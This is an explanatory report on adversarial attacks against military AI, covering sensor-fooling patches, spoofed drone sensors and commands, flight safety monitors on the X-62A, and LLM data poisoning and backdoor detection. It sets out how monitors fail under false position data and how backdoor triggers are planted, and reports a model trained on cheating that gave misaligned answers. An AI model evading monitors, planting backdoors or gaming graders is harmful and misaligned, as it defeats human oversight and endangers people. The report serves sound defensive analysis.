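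In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) say they aim to improve the "battlefield survivability of military assets". Most of them work at China's National University of Defense Technology. Their patch changes how strongly its surface gives off heat radiation without changing its temperature, and can switch between patterns to suit the background. It succeeded in 95.6% of digital tests. In physical tests, fixed patches succeeded 76.6% of the time on average, and the switchable one succeeded up to 91.6% of the time.

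Switching patterns avoids some of the drawbacks of averaging, since no single pattern has to suit both a city and a forest. But a person or an automated system has to choose the right pattern at the right time. The results do not show that the technique would hide a tank, because the method targets pedestrian detectors and a patch may not cover a tank's hot engine and exhaust.

Older infrared attacks often used bulbs or heating films, which needed a power supply and, as *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) notes, were harder to deploy for long periods. Newer passive materials avoid these problems. The success rates of different designs may not be comparable. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) criticises earlier work for inconsistent evaluation methods and proposes a common set of measures.

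### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite into a detailed image of the ground. It works at night and through cloud, which makes it useful to armed forces for finding vehicles. Its images are hard for people to read, and analysts with many of them depend on software to recognise targets. An operator would be less likely to notice an odd bright spot in a radar image than a strange pattern on a car roof in a photograph.

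Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated an attacker who places metal reflectors on and around a vehicle so that a recognition model mistakes it for something else. With four reflectors and no knowledge of the radar's viewing angle, the attack fooled the model in 69.1% of views. Four reflectors that also faced all four sides but were placed at random fooled it in only 7.4%, so extra bright spots alone do not explain the attack's success.

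When the attacker knew the angle exactly, the success rate rose to as much as 99.2%. Earlier studies assumed this knowledge, so very high success rates in those studies apply to an unusually well-informed attacker. The assumption is more realistic for a satellite, whose orbit other countries can track, than for a drone that can change course.

All of these results come from simulation. According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on SAR recognition. Their simulation leaves out radar shadows and the echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors. It also assumes that the reflectors are placed precisely, and the attacker has to realign them if the vehicle moves. A real attack could work less well for any of these reasons.

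*SRAW-Attack* (2026) proposes another attack on SAR recognition and says that designing effective attacks suited to the special properties of radar images is an open problem. Radar operators have faced reflectors and other physical deception for decades, so radar can be deceived even without a demonstrated AI attack. Researchers have not yet shown how much the weaknesses of neural networks add to these older methods.

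### Radio-signal classifiers

A radio-signal classifier identifies a signal's modulation, the way it carries information, which can help an operator work out what kind of transmitter is nearby. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) describes an attack that adds a small disturbance to a signal so that the classifier misidentifies the modulation. This works like an attack on an image, except that the many small changes are to successive samples of a radio wave instead of pixels.

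Recent studies of defences against these attacks use stored data. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses signals of 24 modulation types, all at one fairly low level of background noise. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) uses a dataset of 220,000 samples covering 11 modulation types and runs its attack tests at the same noise level. In both studies, the researchers alter the samples on a computer.

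A real transmitter would have to get its disturbance to the enemy's receiver at the right strength and time, despite changes caused by distance, reflections and noise. The difficulty is similar to that of moving from a digital patch to a printed one, and results on stored signals cannot show how much of the attack's effect would remain after transmission.

### Defences and how they fail

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it the correct answers. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs under attack, where ordinary models get almost none right. Those attacks could change every pixel slightly, and training against them does not necessarily protect a model from a strong change in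 one place, such as a patch. Woo and Lee therefore recommend training aerial detectors on patches in physically realistic positions.

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) had a model classify many noisy copies of an image and took the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, no change to the image below a certain size can alter it. They certified correct answers for 49% of images on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but only against tiny changes, equivalent to about a third of one brightness level out of 255 per pixel when spread evenly over a typical image.

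*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) describes a defence that guarantees correct classification of some images despite an adversarial patch. It masks different parts of an image in turn, so that at least one mask covers the whole patch, and compares the model's predictions. The method certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against any square patch covering 2% of the image, and classified 83.9% correctly when there was no attack. The guarantee does not cover patches larger than the planned size. If targeting software first crops the image to a single vehicle, a roof decal may cover far more than 2% of what remains.

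Combining different sensors can make attacks harder, because ink that fools an ordinary camera has little effect on an infrared one. How much it helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose an attack fools each of two sensors 75% of the time, independently. If a detection by either sensor is enough to report a vehicle, the vehicle goes unreported 56% of the time. If both sensors must detect it, it goes unreported 94% of the time, which is worse than using one sensor alone. The first rule misses fewer vehicles but produces more false alarms, which can lead operators to ignore the system.

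The assumption that different sensors fail independently can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues describe earlier patches that fool ordinary and infrared cameras at the same time. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao and colleagues (2021) designed objects whose shape deceived driving software that combined a camera with a laser scanner. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. An extra sensor is most useful when it measures something that the same object cannot easily change.

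Tracking an object over time also helps protect against attacks on the detector alone, since an attack that works in one frame may fail in the next. Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, found that such an attack had to succeed more than 98% of the time to affect a typical tracking system. None of the printed vehicle patches came close to that rate. But when the researchers attacked the tracker itself, by shifting the object's apparent position, they needed only about three frames to succeed nearly 100% of the time.

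Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen published defences by adapting the attack to each one. They chose the thirteen as teaching examples, so the result doesn't show that every defence fails. But a defence's score against old attacks is little evidence of how well it would withstand an enemy who has studied it.

A model can also refuse to answer when an input looks suspicious. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* applies this defense to radio signals. Refusing avoids a confident wrong answer but passes the decision to an operator, who may have no other way to identify the signal. An enemy could trigger refusals on purpose to slow the operator down.

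Shrestha and colleagues point to two further difficulties in testing defences against printed patches. Without an ordinary decal for comparison, researchers may credit a defence with removing an effect that the patch's pattern did not cause. Some defences detect patches by their fine detail. Printable decals lack much of that detail, so these defences may do worse against real patches than against digital ones, though the study did not test this.

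DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme addressed the testing problem. Its public results include Armory, a platform for running attacks and defences under the same conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. It also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which Hartnett and colleagues used to make their patches. These tools let a buyer compare defences fairly, but a good score is not evidence that a particular military system can resist an enemy who knows how it works.

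### Research models and fielded systems

Almost all of this evidence comes from models and data that anyone can download. Armed forces rarely publish how their models work or how they perform under attack, and operational radar data are often confidential. The results could therefore make military systems look weaker or stronger than they are.

A military system may be harder to fool because it has better training data, several sensors and a camera that can zoom in. An attacker may also know much less about it than researchers know about YOLOv3. But Du and colleagues note that an attacker could know the model if its developers used open-source software, or could reverse-engineer a copy. Hartnett and colleagues used lightly adapted public models partly because they expected many real users to do the same, and to use them in conditions that differ from the training data.

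Results for one model are also a poor guide to another. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the same decal succeeded against one pixel-labelling model in 1.7% of cases and against another in 76.8%. The more vulnerable model found only 27% of the vehicles even when they had no decal, but the rates also varied widely among the better models. Attacks sometimes do carry over between models. In the radar simulations, an attack designed on one model fooled a different one 76.9% of the time, more often than it fooled the original. To find out whether an attack carries over to the system it intends to use, a buyer has to test it on that system, which is the purpose of DARPA's SABER exercises.

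An attacker would also compare a patch with simpler methods. Hartnett and colleagues point out that cheap camouflage and decoys already exist, and that a realistic attack has to be easier or more effective. Covering a car with a plastic sheet also hides it from a detector. A patch has an advantage if the vehicle must stay in use or if the sheet would attract attention.

A person checking the image would probably notice a large, brightly coloured patch on a roof. But if the detector filters several thousand images down to those an analyst sees, a successful patch keeps that image out of the queue. The analyst then makes an omission error without ever seeing the evidence. Checking a random sample of the rejected images would give the analyst some chance of finding the patch, but would mean spending time on many images that contain nothing.

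## Flight control: simulated attacks and flight tests of safety monitors

When AI flies an aircraft, its commands go straight to the controls, so an attacker who deceives the AI can change how the aircraft flies without a person approving the commands. Most experiments on such attacks have used simulated small drones. Tests of one defence, the safety monitor, have been more realistic, because the US Air Force has flown such monitors on a full-size fighter.

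### False sensor readings

A learned flight controller is a neural network that takes observations, such as position, speed and tilt, and outputs commands many times a second. Like ARTUµ, it learns by trial and error in a simulator.

Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, simulated a quadcopter flying to a set destination while an attacker falsified the readings from one of its sensors. When the attacker made the GPS position drift by 1 to 20 metres for up to a minute, an ordinary learned controller crashed the drone on every mission. The controller kept correcting an error that did not exist, and each correction took the drone further off course.

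The researchers trained their own controller, ARMOR, in two stages. In the first, its inputs included which sensor was under attack, how strong the attack was and how long it lasted. That information isn't available in flight, so in the second stage they trained another network to infer it from the last 200 time steps of flight data. In missions with false GPS data, ARMOR reached the destination 87% of the time and never crashed.

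A simpler controller, trained against an opponent program that interfered with it, completed 82% of missions under the same attack, close to ARMOR's 87%, and also never crashed. The 87% figure applies to an attack the designers had foreseen. ARMOR completed fewer missions when the attack was new to it, though its lead over the simpler controller was much larger. After both were trained only on false GPS, ARMOR completed 60% of missions when the gyroscope readings were false, and the simpler controller completed none. When two sensors came under attacks missing from its training, ARMOR completed only 50% to 55% of missions and crashed in 8% to 10%.

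An attacker may not need to know much about the controller. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked controllers that had learned to complete tasks while obeying safety limits. They developed the attacks using 20 recordings of each controller's normal, safe behaviour and practice in a similar simulator. Small changes to the observations raised the average safety cost, which reflects how long the drone spends in violation, from 0.00 to 256.14 on one simulated drone task and from 0.16 to 54.82 on another. The recorded flights averaged 300 time steps, so the drone in the first task probably spent most of its flight breaking a limit.

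This attacker knew little but could read and change every observation at every step, which would require access inside the aircraft's systems. A false radio signal sent from outside affects fewer sensors and is much less precise. Training the controllers against attacks protected them inconsistently, but discouraging them from changing a command sharply when their input changes slightly did reduce the violations.

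The best way to harden a controller seems to depend on the attack. In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) trained several controllers to steer a simulated drone around moving obstacles, and different controllers performed best at different attack strengths. A program that switched between them produced about 5% more conflict-free paths than a controller trained against attacks in the ordinary way, although the number of conflicts varied more from flight to flight.

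### False commands

An attacker can also change the controller's commands on their way to the motors, without tampering with the sensors. Checking the inputs won't detect this, because both the inputs and the controller's response to them are correct.

In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) simulated this attack on a quadcopter with four commands: pitch, roll, thrust and a gain that sets overall speed. Their defence, ASGARD, puts a small neural network between the controller and the motors. It uses the drone's recent motion and expected next position to work out what the command should have been, and sends the corrected version.

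| Simulated attack | Controller | Missions completed | Missions ending in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False GPS | Ordinary learned controller | 0% | 100% |
| False GPS | ARMOR | 87% | 0% |
| One false command (average of four) | Ordinary learned controller | about 40% | 47% |
| One false command (average of four) | ARMOR | about 50% | about 36% |
| One false command (average of four) | ASGARD | 95% | 0% |
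| All four commands false | Ordinary learned controller | 0% | 100% |
| All four commands false | ARMOR | 0% | 100% |
| All four commands false | ASGARD | 67% | 10% |

ARMOR protects against false sensor readings but does poorly against false commands, as expected, because it doesn't check the commands it passes on. When the interference with the roll command grew gradually, the aircraft crashed on every mission with ARMOR and on none with ASGARD.

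ASGARD can repair only commands that an attacker changed before they reached its correcting network, so someone who could overwrite the corrected command just before the motors read it would bypass the defence. Salehi and Pattabiraman also assume that nobody can alter the network itself, which they place in read-only memory. ASGARD's performance also depends on which attacks the network was trained on. After training only on false gain commands, it completed only 44% of missions with false pitch commands.

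### A learned controller that beat a conventional one

Despite these results, there is evidence that learned controllers are not inherently fragile. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) simulated a 4.9 kg aircraft flying a figure of eight in strong, gusty wind. An opponent program kept changing the aircraft's aerodynamics, within limits taken from flight data. Across 1,000 trials, a controller trained against such an opponent strayed from the path by an average of 2.77 m, compared with 5.96 m for a conventional controller designed from a mathematical model of the aircraft.

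In at least some of the tests, the opponent had practised against a conventional controller, which may have put that type at a disadvantage. But when the aerodynamics changed at random instead, the errors were 2.29 m and 4.98 m, almost the same ratio as with the opponent, so the opponent's practice does not explain the gap. The length of training did matter, since in an earlier comparison of learned controllers, the one with only 100 rounds against an opponent did worst and the one with 500 did best.

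The learned controller's sensors were noisy but had not been tampered with, so whenever the altered aerodynamics pushed the aircraft off its path, the controller received a roughly correct measurement of the error and could respond. A controller given a false position lacks that measurement. The result is good evidence that learned controllers can cope with rough conditions, but it provides little evidence of how they cope with falsified sensor data.

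Nearly all of these figures come from simulation, and most are for quadcopters. A jet has more sensors, and they are better protected, but it moves much faster and cannot stop and hover when something seems wrong.

### How run-time assurance works

Nobody can test a neural network in every situation it might encounter. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, cite an estimate that traditional testing of an autonomous controller may take hundreds of billions of hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need more than 11,000 years to log 100 billion hours. Run-time assurance avoids this problem by making the aircraft's safety depend on a simpler monitor and a backup controller that engineers can analyse.

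Many times a second, the monitor reads the aircraft's state, meaning its position, height, speed and attitude. It predicts the state that the AI's command would lead to. If that state lies inside a "safe set", the monitor passes the command on, and if not, it sends the backup's command instead. Let *x* be the present state, *a* the AI's command, *b*(*x*) the backup's command, *f*(*x*, *a*) the predicted next state and *S* the safe set. The aircraft then receives

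*a*, if *f*(*x*, *a*) is in *S*;
*b*(*x*), otherwise.

Choosing *S* is difficult. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show that including every state within the limits can fail because an aircraft has momentum. Suppose a jet is 200 m above its minimum height and descending at 100 m per second. A monitor that looks one second ahead predicts a height of 100 m above the minimum and approves the command. But if the backup can slow the descent by 20 m per second each second, it needs 250 m to level out, so the jet is already certain to go below the minimum height.

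*S* must therefore contain only states from which the backup can still recover. This keeps the aircraft safe, but the monitor may take over from an AI that was about to pull up anyway. Miller and colleagues used machine learning to find a switching rule that would leave the AI in control for longer without making the aircraft less safe, and the rule did this in most of their simulated scenarios.

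A monitor can also blend the two commands instead of switching between them. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor called Guardrails that works this way. It repeatedly simulates what would happen if the backup took over now, and records the smallest margin *m* by which the aircraft would stay within its limits. The aircraft then receives

(1 − λ)*a* + λ*b*(*x*), where λ = e^(−β*m*) and β is a positive number that the designers choose.

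When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot or AI has almost full control. λ rises to 1 as the margin falls to zero, where the backup has full control. For example, if β is 0.5 and *m* is in seconds, the backup supplies 8% of the command at a margin of five seconds and 61% at one second.

### Flight tests on the X-62A

The X-62A, the Air Force's converted F-16, has an older and blunter monitor. The aircraft's "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force's Test Pilot School, said a trip can be "disconcerting" because things still seem to be going wrong at first, then slowly improve.

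Gray called the AI programs "completely unproven robots", yet he rated every test as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than an ordinary F-16 flight. He was confident because of the safety trips, which engineers left unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft for AI in 2022. This is a good example of specific trust, since he relied on the monitor's long record without extending the same confidence to the AI.

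The first AI flights took place from 1 to 16 December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory said that AI programs from two projects flew the aircraft in 12 tests against simulated opponents, some at long range and some in close dogfights. An official said the safety trips let one team fly a program, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours. The laboratory did not report how often the trips disconnected the AI, which would have shown how often the programs came close to a limit.

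The dogfighting programs came from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) project. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) traces the project to a 2020 simulator tournament between programs from eight companies, whose winner then beat an expert human pilot. The Air Current says the project culminated in a real dogfight between the AI and a human pilot in September 2023. FlightGlobal reports that the two safety pilots never had to intervene, but dates the trials to April 2024, which is probably when DARPA announced them.

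In late 2025, the X-62A received a simulated warning of an incoming surface-to-air missile, and its AI carried out an evasive manoeuvre without the pilot's control. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* quotes an executive at Lockheed Martin, whose Skunk Works research arm ran the project, as saying "the pilot didn't have to do anything". The article doesn't cover how many times the team ran the test or whether the manoeuvre would have defeated a real missile. With an automatic response, an enemy who could trigger a false warning could make the aircraft break off its attack. A safety monitor would allow this, because an evasive turn can stay within every limit the monitor enforces.

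#### Guardrails against a human pilot

Singletary and colleagues flew Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024. In five flights and 14 tests, a human pilot tried to break limits on height, g-force and position. The aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both. In another test, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards a geofence, an invisible boundary the aircraft must not cross, and Guardrails kept the aircraft flying alongside the boundary.

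The researchers report success in all 14 tests, although the aircraft briefly exceeded its g limits by fractions of a g. Fourteen tests are too few to show that the failure rate is low. If the tests were independent, a monitor that failed one time in five would pass all 14 about 4% of the time.

The tests also revealed some weaknesses. The aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against a height limit. It also lost speed rapidly in some tests, because Guardrails did not control speed. The monitor's mathematical guarantee covers only the limits its designers wrote down. It holds only as far as their simplified model, which leaves out wind, matches the real aircraft.

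A hostile human pilot is a reasonable stand-in for a faulty AI, because Guardrails works the same way whatever the source of the command, though an AI might issue faster or stranger commands than a person would. Other studies have tested monitors with neural networks at the controls. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a related monitor steered a simulated X-62A, flown by a neural network, away from another aircraft. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) flew neural networks and a monitor on real quadcopters indoors. A separate camera system measured the quadcopters' positions, so the experiment didn't test the monitor against false position data.

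### Auto GCAS and pilots' trust

The best-known safety monitor in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Flying into the ground has been the leading cause of death in F-16 accidents, as Singletary and colleagues note, partly because hard turns can make pilots black out or become disoriented. The system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

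The Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving F-16 pilots' lives. These saves are strong evidence that the backup works in real emergencies, including some in which the pilot could not have responded. However, a count of saves does not include needless activations or show whether pilots fly lower because they expect the system to rescue them. A pilot whose controls move for no reason during an attack run may stop trusting the system and switch it off. Auto GCAS therefore has to wait until a collision is nearly certain but recovery is still possible, the same balance that Miller and colleagues describe.

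*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) cites psychologists' studies of fighter pilots' trust in Auto GCAS. But Auto GCAS is not AI and takes over for only a few seconds, so pilots' trust in it may not predict their trust in a program that flies a whole dogfight.

DARPA made trust one of ACE's main aims, but public accounts of the X-62A flights include no measurements of it. Safety pilots who never intervene may trust the AI or the safety trips. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a Canadian case study, is the closest published work from flight tests. It uses existing theories to explain how trust rises and falls during normal autonomous flight, but does not address what happens when someone interferes with the system.

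A monitor can itself distort a pilot's trust in the AI. A safety trip is obvious, so the pilot learns that something went wrong. But Guardrails makes its corrections gradual so that the pilot feels no sudden change. If Guardrails were correcting an AI, the pilot might credit the AI with all of the resulting smooth, safe manoeuvres. Displaying λ would show the pilot how much of the flying the backup was doing.

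### When the position is false

A monitor calculates the aircraft's safety margin from the aircraft's own data. If those data are false, the monitor can act too late even when it works as designed.

Suppose a jet is flying at 200 m per second straight towards a geofence. In a 75-degree bank, which pulls just under 4 g, its turning radius is about 1.1 km. Rolling into the turn takes two seconds, during which the jet travels another 400 m. The monitor therefore starts the turn about 1.5 km before the boundary, so that the jet ends up flying parallel to it.

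If an attacker feeds the aircraft a position 3 km further inside the permitted area than it is, the jet will already be 1.5 km outside when the data show it 1.5 km inside the boundary. The turn begins 15 seconds late, and the jet ends up about 3 km beyond the boundary before it flies parallel to it. The monitor would log a correct turn that never crossed the boundary.

In general, if the monitor turns at a distance *m* from the boundary, the position is wrong by *b* and the turn needs a distance *d*, the aircraft stays inside only when

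*m* − *b* ≥ *d*.

Here 1.5 − 3 is −1.5, far short of the 1.5 km required. The monitor could allow for the error by turning the jet 4.5 km before the boundary, but in a square range 40 km across, that would shrink the area in which the jet could fly without triggering a turn from 86% of the range to 60%.

Miller and colleagues describe a more general version of this allowance, in which the monitor starts its prediction from every state the aircraft might be in, instead of a single measured one. This works for ordinary sensor errors because engineers can measure how large they get, but the errors an attacker introduces may be larger.

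Dash and colleagues argue that safety monitors are ineffective against false sensor data for this reason. They tested a hybrid that switched between a learned controller and a conventional one, but not a monitor like Guardrails. With false GPS data, the hybrid crashed in half of its missions. The learned controller alone always crashed, while the two controllers trained to withstand attacks did better than the hybrid.

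### Independent sensors

The usual defense is to give the monitor a second source of position data that the same attack cannot affect. An inertial navigation system measures the aircraft's acceleration and rotation and uses them to calculate its position from a known starting point. It uses no outside signal, so attackers cannot spoof it by radio, but its errors grow over time.

If the inertial position is accurate to within 0.5 km, a monitor that compares it with the satellite position would detect a 3 km shift at once. To avoid false alarms, the monitor must ignore differences of up to 0.5 km, so an attacker could move the satellite position by 0.5 km undetected, or by 1 km if the inertial error happened to lie in the same direction. Turning 2.5 km before the boundary would cover the worst case and keep 77% of the range usable. The second sensor limits how large an undetected position error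 can be, so designers can allow for it.

After an alarm, the monitor must still select which position to use. The cautious choice is the one closer to the boundary. An attacker then gains nothing by making the aircraft appear further inside, but can still force it to turn back by making it appear closer to the boundary. The aircraft stays within its range but may not reach the target it was sent to find.

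Sensors that look independent may share a weakness. Dash and colleagues simulated attacks that included using sound waves to disturb a small drone's gyroscopes and accelerometers, the kinds of instrument that inertial navigation uses. An attacker who has broken into the aircraft's software might also alter both positions before the monitor compares them. Separate sensors protect best when their data also reach the monitor by separate routes.

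### Hazards without a broken part

Traditional safety analysis looks for parts that might fail, so it can miss cases like the geofence example, in which nothing breaks. Hobbs and colleagues used a method that can catch such cases. Analysts take each command that a part of the system can give and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. In the geofence example, the command to turn is correct but comes too late. The analysts then work backwards to the possible causes, which would include a false position.

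They applied the method to a planned test in which an AI-flown aircraft would join a crewed one in formation. The AI aircraft would have three layers of protection: a monitor that adjusts the AI's commands, safety trips and a safety pilot. The plan also called for daylight, clear weather, a minimum height and no other traffic nearby, few of which can be guaranteed in war.

Several layers help much less if they share a weakness. If three layers each missed one danger in 100 and failed independently, all three would miss only one danger in a million. But if all three used the same position data, and those data were false on one flight in 1,000, the false data would be by far the bigger risk. On the test aircraft, the pilot partly solves this problem, because a pilot who looks out of the cockpit and sees the wrong coastline has evidence that does not come from the navigation system.

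### Aircraft without a safety pilot

Uncrewed combat aircraft have no pilot on board to take control as a last resort or keep an independent watch. The Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics in April 2024 to build its first prototypes, FlightGlobal reported. There is little public information about what takes over if the AI fails on such aircraft, including the FQ-44A.

The X-62A's safety trips would not work unchanged on an aircraft without a pilot on board, because their final step is to hand control to that pilot. A remote operator could take over, but only through a radio link that an enemy may jam. Without a remote operator, the backup must not only steady the aircraft but also be able to fly it home, land it or end the flight somewhere harmless, and each of these three options requires reliable position data.

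Roper was willing to accept more risk with cheap drones, but even a cheap drone can endanger people on the ground. An armed drone that crosses a boundary because of false position data could do far more harm than one that crashes inside the boundary.

A monitor also does not check whether the aircraft is attacking the right target. Engineers can write "stay above 18,700 feet" as a formula and compare it with a measured height, but they have no such formula for "this vehicle is a missile launcher and not a school bus". A monitor that used an image classifier to decide would depend on the kind of AI it was meant to guard against. A monitor could stop the aircraft from releasing weapons outside a permitted area, but it would treat the launcher and the bus alike if both were inside.

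## Tampering with training data, models and software

A safety monitor cannot check whether an AI has picked the right target, so the choice depends on the model itself. Tampering changes the model, its training data or the software around it. An attacker can do this years before the mission and from thousands of kilometres away, whereas an attack on sensors leaves the model unchanged and has to take place during the mission.

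Ordinary tests often miss tampering. Suppose someone plants a backdoor that makes a classifier label any vehicle with a certain marking as harmless. The classifier is as accurate as before on every other vehicle, so its test score stays the same unless the test images include the marking. If the marking appears in one image in a million, a test with 10,000 images has about a 1% chance of including it. The attacker can also choose a marking that a camera can detect from far away, whereas an adversarial patch has to exploit whatever weakness the model already has.

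### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Large language models learn from text on the public web, which almost anyone can add to. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a certain share of this text, which would make larger training sets harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share.

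Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and the larger ones generally trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document began normally, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

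The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after a trigger and to write normally without it. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular job. Souly and colleagues taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

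An attacker therefore doesn't have to write more poisoned text as training sets grow, and a larger set offers more places to put it. But the study doesn't show that 250 documents could corrupt a targeting model. Gibberish is easy to notice, and a backdoor that swaps one target label for another might need more examples. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. When they planted a different backdoor, which switched a model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

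When armed forces adapt a general-purpose model, it can already contain a backdoor from the web text it was trained on, and their own fine-tuning data can add another. They can check the fine-tuning data more thoroughly because there is much less of it. But outside contractors often supply such data, and Souly and colleagues note that an adversary could infiltrate those contractors.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

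Diluting suspicious data with clean data as a precaution can make a backdoor stronger, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). They told a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can acquire a trait by training on the output of a copy of itself that has it.

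A fresh copy of the model trained only on the poisoned lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists the model had written for other users, without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training does not explain the change, because a copy trained for as long on the poisoned lists alone still never answered in German.

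Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as an explanation. In outline, let *t* be how strongly the model links German with the task of continuing number lists, and let *m* be how strongly it links German with the name Michael. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so the data require only that

*t* + *m* = 1.

Without clean examples, training tends to link the habit mostly to the task, so *m* stays small and the name has little effect in other conversations. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the habit, which pushes *t* towards 0 and leaves *m* close to 1. The name alone can then switch the model to German.

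The experiment closest to target recognition used a small image classifier. Its training data included 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and were wrongly labeled 7, as well as correctly labeled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When the researchers added the patch to pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier identified 9.8% of them as 7s. After they added 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

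Harmful behaviour can spread in a similar way. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks, paired with an instruction that asked it only to pass the grading script. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. Mixing clean examples into the training data raised the rate to 15.7%.

An inspector who trained a test model on only the suspicious data would probably have approved it in each of these cases. Testing a model trained on the complete mixture is safer, but the inspector still has to guess the trigger. The effect needs a minimum number of poisoned examples and is strongest when the clean data closely resemble the poisoned data. The English-to-German experiment suggests that clean data may help if developers add them after the poisoned data instead of mixing the two.

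A stronger defence is data provenance, a record of where each item came from and who has changed it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that such a record could expose. Large image collections often depend on many separate websites, and an attacker can buy a site's expired address and replace its pictures. Developers who had recorded a digital fingerprint of each original picture, a code computed from the file, would notice the swap. The fingerprint would not reveal poisoning that happened before it was recorded.

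Armed forces can keep such records for images from their own sensors. Doing the same for web text is much harder, and Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet outside data fully.

### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A buyer often receives a finished model without its training data and has to inspect the model itself. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, investigated whether such inspection can reveal tampering. NIST and other test teams built collections of clean and poisoned models. Competing research teams then submitted programs to tell the two apart, which were tested on models the teams had not seen.

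Two methods for detecting backdoors worked best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, but it is less accurate on large models and works better with a set of similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues say it was arguably the more successful method, especially as the models grew.

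The testers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In one round on language models, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, four teams' detectors scored 1.0. The testers then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the scores varied widely, with some as low as about 0.5.

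Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and weak backdoors are not always harder to find. In an earlier round on question-answering models, detectors' scores were less than 0.05 lower on average when the backdoors were weaker. But a buyer should not assume that a detector with a perfect score will find every backdoor. A backdoor that works a third of the time may be enough for an attacker if the system will encounter the trigger often.

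False alarms were a persistent problem in backdoor detection. A clean model can learn a misleading shortcut, such as linking cows with grass, that sets off the detector. Because deliberate backdoors are probably rare, most alarms would be false, as with radar alarms when hostile contacts are rare. Investigating these alarms could still be worthwhile, since an enemy can exploit accidental weaknesses as well as planted ones.

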